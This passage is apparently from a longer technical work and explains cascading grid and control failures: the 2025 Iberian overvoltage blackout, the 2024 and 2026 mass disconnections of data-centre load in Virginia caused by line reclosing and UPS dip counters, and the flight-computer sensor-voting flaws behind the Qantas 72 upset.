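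| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips | |
| 12:33:29 | Blackout | |

These figures are approximate. *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025), by Spain's grid operator Red Eléctrica, also gives 355 MW for the first trip, but 582, 118 and about 1,170 MW for the later ones.

The sequence began without a fault. About 500 MW of the early loss came from large renewable plants that lowered their output. Plants can do this very quickly when market prices or schedules change, and the panel found that some of these output changes affected the voltage about as much as switching a piece of grid equipment. Because the plants operated at a fixed power factor, they absorbed less reactive power as their output fell, and the voltage rose.

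Near Granada, a transformer connected several plants to the 400 kV network. Just before it tripped, those plants were supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a scholarly reconstruction based on the panel's findings. When the transformer tripped, the grid lost 355 MW of supply, a small amount for a country with a demand of about 25,000 MW, but it also lost the absorption, which raised a voltage that was already climbing.

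From then on the process fed itself:

1. High voltage trips a plant.
2. The grid loses the reactive power that the plant was absorbing, so the voltage rises.
3. The lines that carried the plant's output now carry less current, absorb less reactive power themselves, and raise the voltage further.
4. The higher voltage trips more plants.

The first trip at Badajoz came nineteen seconds after the Granada trip, and the next group tripped less than a second later. Each group was larger than the last, so the cascade ratio was above one, at least in megawatts.

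The loss of generation also made the frequency fall. The Iberian grid drew more and more power from France until it could no longer stay synchronized with the French grid, and protection systems disconnected the lines between them. Portugal had no disconnections until 12:33:18. It lost power because it shared a grid with Spain. Restoring supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

### Plants that tripped too early

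Only some of the plants disconnected at voltages where the rules allowed it. The panel found that some plants had thresholds below the required level, and that some tripped instantly, without the delay that would have kept them connected through a brief rise in voltage. Digital Substation reports at least ten trips that broke the requirements.

A third defect was where the protection measured voltage. Many Spanish renewable plants share a collector substation, often owned by another company, which gathers their output at 220 kV and feeds it through a transformer to the 400 kV grid. Ride-through rules apply at the point where the plants connect to the grid. Enlit World reports that the protection at Granada measured the 220 kV side, while the voltage on the 400 kV side was 417.9 kV. That was within the normal range, even under the stricter limit that applies elsewhere in Europe.

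Transformers can adjust the ratio between their two sides, but they do so slowly to avoid reacting to every fluctuation. EPRI notes that fast voltage changes on the 400 kV side produced high voltages on the 220 kV side, so the voltage there may actually have been too high. If so, the relay at Granada measured correctly and protected local equipment from a local problem, unlike in the Blue Cut fire, where the low frequency was a measurement error. A longer delay in Spain might have given the transformer time to adjust, but a persistent high voltage would eventually have tripped the plants anyway.

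The Badajoz trips are harder to classify. The measured voltage on the 400 kV network was 435.4 kV at one of them, just above the level at which some generators could disconnect. But that figure may include the rise that the trip itself caused, because the instruments calculate each value over a short window, according to Modern Power Systems' account of the panel's interim report of October 2025. At that stage the panel did not know why either trip happened.

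In *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, a presentation of the interim findings, Gouverneur reports serious difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies. Bialek says the causes of many trips are still unknown. Nobody can therefore say how much of the lost generation tripped too early, or whether the grid would have survived if every plant had followed the rules.

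### A limit with no margin

Even if every generator had followed the rules, there would have been little margin between the highest voltage allowed on the network and the voltages at which generators could disconnect. A Spanish operating rule from 1998 allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV for short periods. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 kV or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service.

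| Voltage on the 400 kV network | What it means |
|---|---|
| 417.9 kV | Measured when the Granada transformer tripped |
| 420 kV | Upper limit in Portugal and in the common European range |
| 435 kV | Spain's upper limit for short periods; some generators may disconnect above it |
| 440 kV | The remaining generators may disconnect above it |
| about 444 kV | Typical trip setting for inverters at this level, after about one second |

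The last figure, from a presentation by EPRI (2025), suggests that many plants had settings slightly more tolerant than the minimum. Still, an operator could let the voltage rise to 435 kV without breaking a rule, and the next small rise could then disconnect generators. With a limit of 420 kV, the margin would have been 15 to 20 kV.

The official European scale for classifying grid incidents was even less sensitive. It records a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, and voltage in Spain exceeded 440 kV for 16 seconds. The oscillations did not count as violations either, according to an extract from the final report in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). This did not affect the outcome, because the scale is used to classify incidents afterwards, but the 30-second threshold shows that its designers expected voltage problems to develop more slowly.

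### Solar panels that nobody could see

Thousands of small solar systems also disconnected. Rooftop inverters have their own overvoltage protection, and data from two manufacturers showed that they tripped as the voltage on the transmission grid rose. Neither Red Eléctrica nor the local distribution companies could monitor or control most systems below 1 MW.

When a rooftop solar system disconnects, grid operators see extra demand, because the household starts to draw from the grid the power it had been producing. In the minute before the Granada trip, the net demand of local networks rose by about 317 MW. The panel attributes part of this rise to rooftop systems disconnecting. Many appliances also use more power when the voltage is higher.

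Extra demand usually lowers the voltage. But southwestern Spain was sending surplus power to other regions over long lines, and as local networks took more of that power, some of the lines carried less. According to the panel, this lighter load raised the voltage further.

These systems were too numerous and too poorly monitored for anyone to measure how much each one contributed. The panel recommends an urgent study of their behaviour and new rules requiring small solar systems to stay connected during high voltage.

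### Why the automatic defences failed

Spain and Portugal both had automatic load shedding, set to act in stages as frequency falls. The panel found that it worked as designed on 28 April. It began at 12:33:19, after the grid had lost more than 2,500 MW of generation.

Load shedding could probably have contained the Ohio blackout. In Spain, however, high voltage caused the shortage of generation, and cutting demand raised the voltage further. Disconnecting customers reduced the load on the lines again. It also removed more absorption of reactive power, because most customers' equipment absorbs it. According to Bialek, more generators tripped as a result. Load shedding can also disconnect rooftop solar on the same local lines as the customers, which reduces the benefit to frequency.

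Reactors could have lowered the voltage, but only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to decide on and make each connection by hand, and they had less than a minute before the Granada trip. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning, and suggests that so many could have made it harder for operators to track the grid's condition. The panel's simulations indicate that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade.

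The panel's simulation is good evidence that more inertia alone would not have prevented the blackout. Inertia is the energy stored in the heavy spinning parts of conventional generators, and it slows changes in frequency. Wind and solar plants provide little of it, and some commentators blamed the blackout on this shortage. When the panel simulated the event with much more inertia, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Conventional plants could still have helped if they had been running in the south and controlling voltage properly.

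### The dispute over responsibility

In its own report, submitted in June 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) said that it had made its usual daily calculations, which assumed that all generators would meet their legal obligations. On this view, the planning was sound, but conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have and other plants disconnected when they should have stayed on. The report's recommendations include reviewing overvoltage settings to prevent "incorrect" disconnections.

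The generating companies blamed the way Red Eléctrica ran the grid. EPRI's review, which the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, supports much of their case, although EPRI says it does not assign blame. EPRI describes a voltage problem that had existed for years, with repeated breaches of the limits and frequent disconnections. It also points to the small number of voltage-controlling plants that day and questions whether Red Eléctrica met its own published minimum. The companies gave EPRI measurements and control-room recordings that outsiders lacked, but they chose what to provide.

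In a report that same month, the Spanish government's committee faulted the operator for scheduling too little voltage control, and the plants that were supposed to provide it for not delivering enough. It did not blame renewable energy as such. Sanchez Molina finds in *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout* that ENTSO-E's account fundamentally agrees with the government's.

The final report contains findings that each party can use against the others. The rules require generators to meet their reactive power target at least 75% of the time, and the report found that several large conventional generators did not. But the rules set no response time and no financial penalty for missing the target. The panel also criticised the manual reactors and the wide voltage range. It declined to assign legal responsibility.

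Red Eléctrica's defence is the weakest of these arguments in one respect, because an operator that depends on a service needs to check that it is getting it and hold some reserve in case it isn't. But the regulator shares some of the blame. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewables and was waiting for approval to change the rules.

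In April 2026 the regulator, the CNMC, opened proceedings against the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power generation companies for alleged "serious" ones.

Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's renewable energy policy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, and that the government and some experts rejected the criticism. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said that the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. The technical findings largely support him, but Spain had built wind and solar plants faster than it had adapted the rules for operating them, and those plants made up most of the generation that disconnected. Portugal's experience suggests that a grid can avoid the voltage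 problem by requiring wind and solar plants to help control voltage.

### What has changed

Most of the panel's recommendations would help break the loop in which rising voltage disconnects generators and their loss raises voltage further. The panel recommends that wind and solar plants respond to voltage directly, that rapid changes in their output be smoothed, and that shunt reactors switch automatically. It also recommends that Spain keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV, which would restore a margin below the voltages at which generators disconnect.

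The panel wants grid operators to verify generators' protection settings and investigate every unexpected trip during normal operation. Investigating these trips could be especially useful, because a plant that trips too early on a quiet day reveals a bad setting while doing little harm. EPRI's account suggests that Spain had many such warnings before April 2025. The panel also recommends that emergency schemes react to fast changes in voltage, because it judged the existing ones "not sufficiently equipped" for this kind of collapse.

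The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no power to monitor them. Bialek reports that Red Eléctrica has begun to authorise renewable plants to provide voltage control and that Spain has adopted further rules on voltage and stability. American regulators acted earlier, and federal orders already required renewable generators to provide reactive power and ride-through by the time of NERC's report on the Blue Cut fire, according to National Law Review's *NERC Issues Recommendations on Inverter-related Solar Outages*. Rules for generators do not cover large customers such as data centres, which can also disconnect together.

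ENTSO-E called the Iberian blackout the first of its kind in Europe, but the panel found some of its causes very similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeastern Europe. It amended two recommendations from the investigation of that incident instead of writing new ones. Three weeks after the Iberian blackout, North Macedonia also lost power. ENTSO-E (2026) concluded that the country's grid operator had run the grid above the 420 kV limit until every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped.

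### Line overloads in a zero-carbon Europe

Line overloads, which spread the Ohio blackout, may become a greater danger in Europe. In *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (*Joule*, 4 December 2026), Titz, Kaiser and colleagues simulated line-overload cascades with carbon emissions ranging from roughly today's level down to zero.

The researchers kept the existing transmission network and used a computer model to find the cheapest mix of generation for each emissions target. They then removed every possible pair of transmission circuits, about 1.1 billion cases per target, and recalculated the flows. If another line was overloaded, the simulation removed it and recalculated until the overloads stopped or the grid split into separate parts.

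Each part then had too much or too little generation. The researchers calculated how fast its frequency would change:

rate of change = 50 Hz × power imbalance ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy).

They assumed that a region would black out completely if its frequency changed faster than 1 Hz per second. For example, an imbalance of 10 gigawatts in a region with 500 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy changes the frequency by 0.5 Hz per second, which the region survives. With 200 gigawatt-seconds, the rate is 1.25 Hz per second, and the region blacks out.

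At zero emissions, blackouts were about ten times as common as in the scenario close to today's grid. Those that cut off more than 80% of demand were about a hundred times as common, though still rare. Power had to travel further from windy and sunny regions, and fewer conventional generators were there to provide inertia. These figures apply only after two circuits have failed together, and the study does not estimate how often that would happen. The study also assumes that Europe builds no new transmission lines, so its results are more a warning about what happens without investment than a forecast.

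Countermeasures look affordable. Titz and colleagues estimate that adding enough inertia to return the risk of the largest blackouts to the reference level would cost about €1.1 billion a year. The alternative is to strengthen selected lines and keep the added capacity in reserve. SMC España's *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) gives a range of €1.1 to €2.5 billion a year for the two approaches, or about 2% of what Europe now spends on its electricity system.

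The study does not model the kind of failure that struck Spain. Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, told SMC España that the study's simplified calculation of power flows cannot represent voltage instability. Titz and colleagues themselves class the Iberian blackout as mainly a voltage problem. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. Extra inertia did not prevent the Iberian grid's collapse in ENTSO-E's simulations, and lines with spare capacity could make high voltage harder to control unless operators add reactors, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power.

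## Data centres that left the grid together: Virginia, 2024 and 2026

In Spain, the grid ran short of power as generators disconnected one after another. A grid can also end up with too much power when large customers disconnect together. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, which house the servers that run websites, cloud services and AI models. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid there during a disturbance that lasted 82 seconds. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW left in a similar way.

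Both times, a single 230 kV line failed and the utility's protection isolated it correctly. The data centres switched to backup supplies, as their own protection required, and kept computing. The equipment on both sides followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. Different companies owned the equipment, and nobody had coordinated the settings.

### Line reclosing and backup power

Most short circuits on overhead lines are temporary. Lightning or a falling branch starts an arc, the breakers at both ends of the line open, and the arc goes out. Many transmission lines therefore have breakers that close again automatically after a set delay to re-energise the line, as the reclosers on PG&E's rural lines do under ordinary settings. If the fault has gone, the line stays in service. Otherwise, the current surges again and protection reopens the breaker. After a fixed number of attempts, the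 breaker locks out and stays open until a person closes it.

This test can detect a lasting fault only by recreating the short circuit. Each failed attempt lowers the voltage across the surrounding area for a few hundredths of a second.

Servers and their cooling equipment are sensitive to such dips, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) that take over as soon as the voltage drops. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review of the 2024 event, describes the main types. Some data centres use large battery units of 2 to 5 MW, and others put a 3 to 4 kW unit in each rack of servers. The batteries last only long enough to cover a short disturbance or start a backup generator. Once the voltage recovers, a battery UPS normally returns the servers to the grid, so the grid operator sees demand disappear and then immediately return. A rotary UPS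 uses the energy of a spinning flywheel while a diesel engine starts. It does not return to the grid quickly, and staff usually have to switch it back by hand.

Some data centres also count dips. In its typical form, the logic works like this:

1. At each new dip, the controller counts the dips in the past minute.
2. If the count is one or two, the UPS covers the dip and the site returns to the grid.
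3. If the count reaches three, the site moves to its backup supply and stays there until a person reconnects it.

This rule is probably meant to protect the site from a supply that is about to fail, and to save batteries that can't cover many interruptions. Counting dips is a form of validation, since the site tolerates two before it takes the more drastic step. It works well when the dips have separate causes. But a line that recloses onto a lasting fault produces several dips from one cause, and each one is counted as new evidence. The cumulative-sum detector has the same weakness when its samples are not independent.

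### Six dips in 82 seconds

At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. The reclosing scheme allowed three attempts at each end of the line, the first simultaneous and the others staggered. Voltage in the area repeatedly dipped to between 25% and 40% of normal.

The times and durations below come from NERC's table. The last column follows from the times.

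| Dip | Time | Seconds after first dip | Duration (ms) | Cause | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19:00:23.351 | 0 | 42 | Arrester fails | 1 |
| 2 | 19:00:23.883 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends reclose | 2 |
| 3 | 19:00:39.211 | 15.9 | 58 | End A recloses | 3 |
| 4 | 19:00:44.630 | 21.3 | 50 | End B recloses | 4 |
| 5 | 19:01:39.600 | 76.2 | 66 | End A recloses | 2 |
| 6 | 19:01:45.016 | 81.7 | 59 | End B recloses | 2 |

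At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. By then the voltage had been low for a total of 0.17 seconds. As with the Sammis-Star relay in 2003, the measurements were accurate but the response did not suit the situation, because the grid could still supply the data centres. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the reclosing sequence and the dip counters. The other 240 MW or so probably came from the ordinary behaviour of battery and rotary supplies, which the review also found among the affected sites.

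No utility equipment disconnected any of this demand. The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The lines carried less current, so the voltage also rose, to 7% above normal. Operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitors, which produce reactive power, whereas the shunt reactors that Spain needed absorb it. Neither rise was dangerous, but grid planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, and the operators had not expected to lose so much demand at once.

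### Reclosing times that would have kept the count below three

A site that leaves after three dips in a minute will stay if each dip comes more than 60 seconds after the dip before last:

t(n + 2) − t(n) > 60 seconds, where t(n) is the time of dip n.

In 2024 the third dip came 15.9 seconds after the first, and the fourth 20.7 seconds after the second. The last two dips met the condition by 0.4 seconds. The next table applies the same test to some other reclosing schemes, with everything else about the event unchanged.

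| Reclosing scheme | Dips, in seconds after the first | Most dips in any minute |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 0, 0.5, 15.9, 21.3, 76.2, 81.7 | 4 |
| No half-second attempt | 0, 15.9, 21.3, 76.2, 81.7 | 3 |
| Only end A makes the later attempts | 0, 0.5, 15.9, 76.2 | 3 |
| Both of these changes | 0, 15.9, 76.2 | 2 |
| All later attempts 45 seconds later | 0, 0.5, 60.9, 66.3, 121.2, 126.7 | 2 |
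| No attempts after the half-second one | 0, 0.5 | 2 |

A 45-second delay would have been enough, but with less than a second to spare. A fault that clears in a few seconds would then keep the line out for a minute instead of 15 seconds, and other lines would have to carry its load in the meantime. That seems a small problem compared with losing 1,260 MW of demand for hours.

Still, a utility can't solve the whole problem this way. Three dips in a minute is only the typical setting, so other sites may disconnect after fewer dips or more. In a thunderstorm, faults on several lines can also cause three dips within a minute, however slowly each line recloses. Changing the counters would handle more of these cases. No minute in 2024 contained more than four dips, so a limit of five would have kept the sites connected.

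NERC published its review in January 2025 and advised utilities to consider voltage-sensitive customers when they configure reclosing. A month later, on 17 February, another disturbance in the same part of Virginia caused a loss of about 1,500 MW.

### The larger loss of July 2026

PJM runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, and Dominion Energy is the local utility in northern Virginia. Matthew Wharton of PJM and staff from Dominion presented the sequence of events two weeks later in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). Dominion calls its findings preliminary.

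| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line trips, recloses at once and trips again |
| 07:56:25 | One end recloses and trips |
| 07:56:30 | The other end recloses and trips |
| 07:56:33 | 2,970 MW of demand leaves |
| 07:57:25 | The first end recloses, trips and locks out |
| 07:57:30 | The other end recloses, trips and locks out |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves; a capacitor bank disconnects |
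| 07:57:54 and 07:58:14 | Two more capacitor banks disconnect |
| 07:59:05 and 07:59:55 | Two reactors connect |

The later reclosing attempts came 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first trip. These intervals are within a second of those in 2024, so NERC's advice had apparently not changed the reclosing scheme on this line.

The timing also suggests that dip counters caused much of the first loss, since the third dip came eight seconds before the time Dominion recorded for that loss. But neither company has named counters as the cause. In its slides, PJM says only that the transfer was probably due to how the data centres respond to abnormal voltage.

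The second loss came 67 seconds after the first. According to PJM, the voltage rose when the first group of data centres left the grid, which caused the second group to leave. This resembles the loop in Spain, but the second group was only 37% of the size of the first, and no third group left. Capacitors disconnected automatically as the voltage rose, nearby power stations absorbed reactive power, and operators connected reactors. PJM's explanation is plausible, but the last two reclosing attempts came only 15 and 10 seconds before the second loss, and the published timeline does not rule out that they contributed.

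The two recorded losses add up to 4,069 MW, more than either PJM's total of about 3,800 MW or Dominion's of 3,869 MW. Some data centres in the first group may have reconnected before the second group disconnected, or the figures may be rough. Utility Dive reports that PJM's total demand fell by 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Demand in Dominion's area fell by 22%.

Frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. PJM told power stations to reduce output and brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes. The standard allows 30 minutes. The data centres returned to the grid within half an hour, much sooner than in 2024. McLaughlin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

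Dominion found that all its protection worked as designed. Each time the line was energised, the relays cleared the fault within two or three cycles of the current, or at most 0.05 seconds. The fault began when a conductor pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. The apparent cause was overheating from improperly tightened bolts. Dominion scheduled a formal root-cause analysis for September 2026, so this explanation is provisional too.

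The loss of 3,869 MW could have been larger. Dominion's two main clusters of data centres, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, have maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW, or about 6,440 MW combined, though they may not reach those levels at the same time.

### Why data centres leave so readily

Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains the operators' reasoning in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. The views are his own, not the company's. Moving to battery power costs a data centre almost nothing, while a rack of servers that loses power can be very expensive, so it makes sense to switch to batteries even on weak evidence of a problem.

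PG&E's fast-trip settings are based on the same reasoning, but the harm from a data centre's needless transfer falls on the grid and its other users, so the owner has little reason to consider it. The harm from any one site is also negligible, and becomes serious only when many sites leave the grid together.

Data centres disconnect from the grid together because they have much in common. Companies copied successful designs from one campus to the next, and Savalia thinks this is why so many sites now trip at the same moment. Operators chose their settings when the industry was too small to have a noticeable effect on the grid. All the sites near a failed line also measure a similar voltage dip. This is a common-cause failure, even though each site's equipment works as its owner intends.

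To ride through disturbances, the owners would have to let them reach further into their buildings, and give grid planners their protection settings and fault recorder data. Some equipment needs only new settings, but other equipment runs software that its manufacturer never meant customers to adjust, or needs a redesign that takes years. Savalia says some existing equipment can't ride through disturbances.

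### The grid operators' case

PJM thinks that the July fault was routine, that protection cleared it normally, and that data centres should have stayed connected. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and were "disconnecting too early". According to Baxtel, Dominion's head of utilities, Ed Baine, told investors that the company typically expects data centres to ride through such events.

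When several thousand megawatts of demand disappear, power stations have to cut their output quickly, and those already running at their minimum can't go any lower. If a large block of demand then comes back without warning, the grid may suddenly be short of power or have difficulty holding its voltage. NERC wants grid operators to agree in advance with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

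Savalia accepts most of this case but disagrees with Bernabeu's diagnosis. He argues that two uncoordinated protection schemes caused the 2024 loss, not oversensitive equipment. The evidence favours him for 2024. A drop to 25% or 40% of normal voltage is severe, and it is reasonable for a UPS to cover it with batteries. Most of the damage came from the counters, which kept the sites off the grid for hours after the voltage had recovered. The second loss of 2026 fits Bernabeu's description better, if PJM is right that high voltage caused it.

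Owens, the founder of the energy data platform AIxEnergy.io, describes a proposal from Ireland's grid operators that would let a data centre switch to backup during a voltage dip, but would generally require it to restore at least 90% of its earlier demand within half a second of the fault clearing and the voltage recovering. A site with a dip counter that locks it onto backup would not meet this requirement. Ireland has had four losses of data-centre demand since 2022, growing from 74 MW in the first to 387 MW in May 2025. The proposal is still with the regulator.

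There is also evidence that changing settings works. Between November 2020 and March 2023, faults near a large industrial plant on the Texas coast caused eight sudden drops in demand of roughly 400 to 700 MW each. Owens reports that changes to the plant's motor drives and internal controls later improved its ride-through. The same kind of remedy is harder to apply across dozens of data centres with different owners and suppliers than at a single plant.

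### The rules

American regulators were working on the problem before the July event. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), with seven "essential actions" for utilities and grid operators. "Computational load" covers data centres and cryptocurrency mines. An earlier alert had found that most responding organisations had no adequate way to handle the risks from such customers. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the stronger alert was needed because these losses and other power swings take only seconds, which leaves people little or no time to respond.

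Several of the actions address the gaps that the 2024 event exposed. Planners should obtain each site's UPS settings, find out when it would leave the grid and return, and then simulate losing many sites at once. Before a site opens, the utility should, if possible, raise and lower its voltage by 10% with the computers running, and it should install recorders to capture how the site behaves in real faults. Utilities should also work with customers to improve their ride-through "where possible" and within the limits of the equipment. Recipients had to answer NERC's questions by 3 August, but they do not have to carry out the actions, and NERC cannot penalise them if they don't.

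On 16 July, six days before the larger loss, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, ordered NERC to write binding standards. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the first phase and 1 March 2027 for a plan for the second. FERC wanted more certainty than voluntary timelines could provide.

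According to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026), NERC submitted its proposals in November. The first phase was to cover the conditions that a utility sets for connecting a data centre and the data it needs to model one. NERC expects to add a minimum requirement for ride-through in 2027. The first standards would therefore help planners predict a loss like the one in July but would not require data centres to prevent it.

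The standards would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or above, as Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. An earlier draft had set the limits at 20 MW and 60 kV. The higher limits spare smaller operators a good deal of work, but they also leave out sites that may use the same UPS settings as the large ones and respond to the same voltage dips.

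Regional grid operators can move sooner. In June FERC asked PJM to show that its rules for large customers were adequate, and in September Egan and Choi (2026) presented a proposal for voltage and frequency ride-through to PJM's planning committee. PJM (2026) filed its proposal with FERC on 16 November. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has proposed separate reliability requirements for sites above 50 MW with at least 25 MW of computing equipment, according to *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026).

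Texas is further ahead. Its utility commission approved ride-through requirements for large electronic loads on 9 July 2026, and they took effect on 1 August. Cooper (2026) writes in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to open, and takes this as proof that firm rules need not slow construction. Cooper runs ON.energy, a vendor in this market. Nobody yet knows how these sites will behave in a real fault.

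| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Minimum ride-through? |
|---|---|---|
| NERC alert | Issued in May; actions voluntary | No |
| NERC standards, first phase | Submitted to FERC in November | No |
| NERC standards, second phase | Plan due 1 March 2027 | Expected |
| PJM proposal | Filed with FERC on 16 November | Yes |
| Texas requirements | In force since 1 August | Yes |

Texas also gives owners a reason to disclose what their equipment can do, because a site that documents better performance than the default assumption gets a more favourable model. If a site's settings are in doubt, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, tells planners to assume that the site will disconnect whenever the voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and will stay disconnected for the rest of the simulation. All of the 2024 dips met that condition.

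Existing data centres are the harder problem, because David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, said that the requirements need to be in place before the load connects, and thousands of megawatts are already connected in Virginia. A September draft by PJM (2026) would give sites that are already operating, under construction or well advanced in planning until 1 November 2027 to comply, or until a year after they start operating if that is later. PJM could require an existing site to comply sooner if the site was making the voltage unstable.

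## Flight computers that acted on false readings: Qantas 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX

A relay can check a reading by waiting to see whether it persists. An aircraft about to stall has little time to wait, so designers install several sensors and compare their readings. In October 2008 a brief gap in that comparison caused an Airbus A330 to dive suddenly, throwing passengers against the ceiling. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a flight-control function acted on one sensor without checking the other. In October 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down, and the suspected cause is corrupted data inside a computer, which a comparison of sensors might not catch. The computers in all three cases followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

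### The arithmetic of sensor voting

Suppose a sensor gives a false alarm 1% of the time when nothing is wrong and misses 1% of real faults. A designer with two or three such sensors can choose how many must agree before the system acts. If the sensors fail independently, the error rates are as follows.

| The system acts when | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports a fault | 1% | 1% |
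| Either of two sensors reports a fault | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors report a fault | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| At least two of three sensors report a fault | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, the designer can make one kind of error very rare but roughly doubles the other. A third sensor reduces both. Two-of-three voting goes wrong only if exactly two sensors are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

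3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

Many systems measure the same quantity with three sensors and use the middle value, so one wildly wrong sensor has almost no effect on the result. If the readings are 2.1, 2.3 and 50.6 degrees, the middle value is 2.3, while the average is 18.3.

These figures depend heavily on the sensors failing independently. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a shared cause, such as ice, that affects all three at once. Each sensor is still wrong 1% of the time, but two-of-three voting is now wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as when the sensors fail independently. Most of these errors come from the shared cause, and adding more sensors of the same kind would not prevent them.

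### Qantas flight 72

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. When the flight computers on an A330 calculate that the angle is too large, they lower the nose, and the pilots cannot override that command.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three units that supply data on air and motion began to send spikes, or brief false values. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit was probably attaching the label for one quantity to the value of another. Its self-tests flagged the motion data as invalid but passed the air data, which included the angle of attack. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of false stall and overspeed warnings.

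The flight computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings 25 times a second. They normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, with two safeguards:

1. If a reading differed too much from the middle value for more than one second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. As soon as sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers held their last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next readings from sensors 1 and 2 without comparing them with the middle value.

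The first safeguard dealt with lasting errors and the second with brief ones. But two spikes could get past both safeguards if each spike lasted less than a second and the later spike was present when the hold ended. Airbus reproduced the dive in a simulation with the values below.

| Seconds after the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° |
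| 0 | First spike | 2.3° (held) |
| Less than 1 | Back to 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 | Second spike, 50.6° | 26° (average of 50.6° and 2.3°) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 50.6° | 26° |
| After 1.6 | Back to 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

A limit on how fast the value could change normally softened the effect of a sudden false reading. In this case it made the effect slightly worse, because it did not apply to the first reading after a hold but did apply when the spike ended, so the false angle took longer to disappear.

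Two protective functions responded to the false angle and together moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, by 10 degrees. The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but the computers did not respond to it for about two seconds.

The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, and people not wearing belts were injured more often and more severely. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed safely.

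A coincidence of this kind becomes likely if spikes are frequent enough. If spikes occur at random and are present 1% of the time, each hold has about a 1% chance of ending during one. Over 100 holds, the chance that at least one ends during a spike is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a safeguard can filter nearly every spike, as the computers on flight 72 did, and still fail during a single flight.

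A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes after the first. A different primary flight computer was in charge by then, because the previous computer's two channels, which checked each other, had disagreed during the first dive. The replacement used the same rules for the angle of attack, so it made the same mistake. Further disagreements then put the aircraft into a simpler control mode, which limited the second dive because it lacked one of the two protective functions.

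### How the gap got into the design

Airbus had a good reason for not using the middle value: two of the three sensors can be wrong in the same way. Sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right, where both can give false readings when the aircraft flies slightly sideways. This happened on a test flight of the closely related A340 in December 1991, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was correct.

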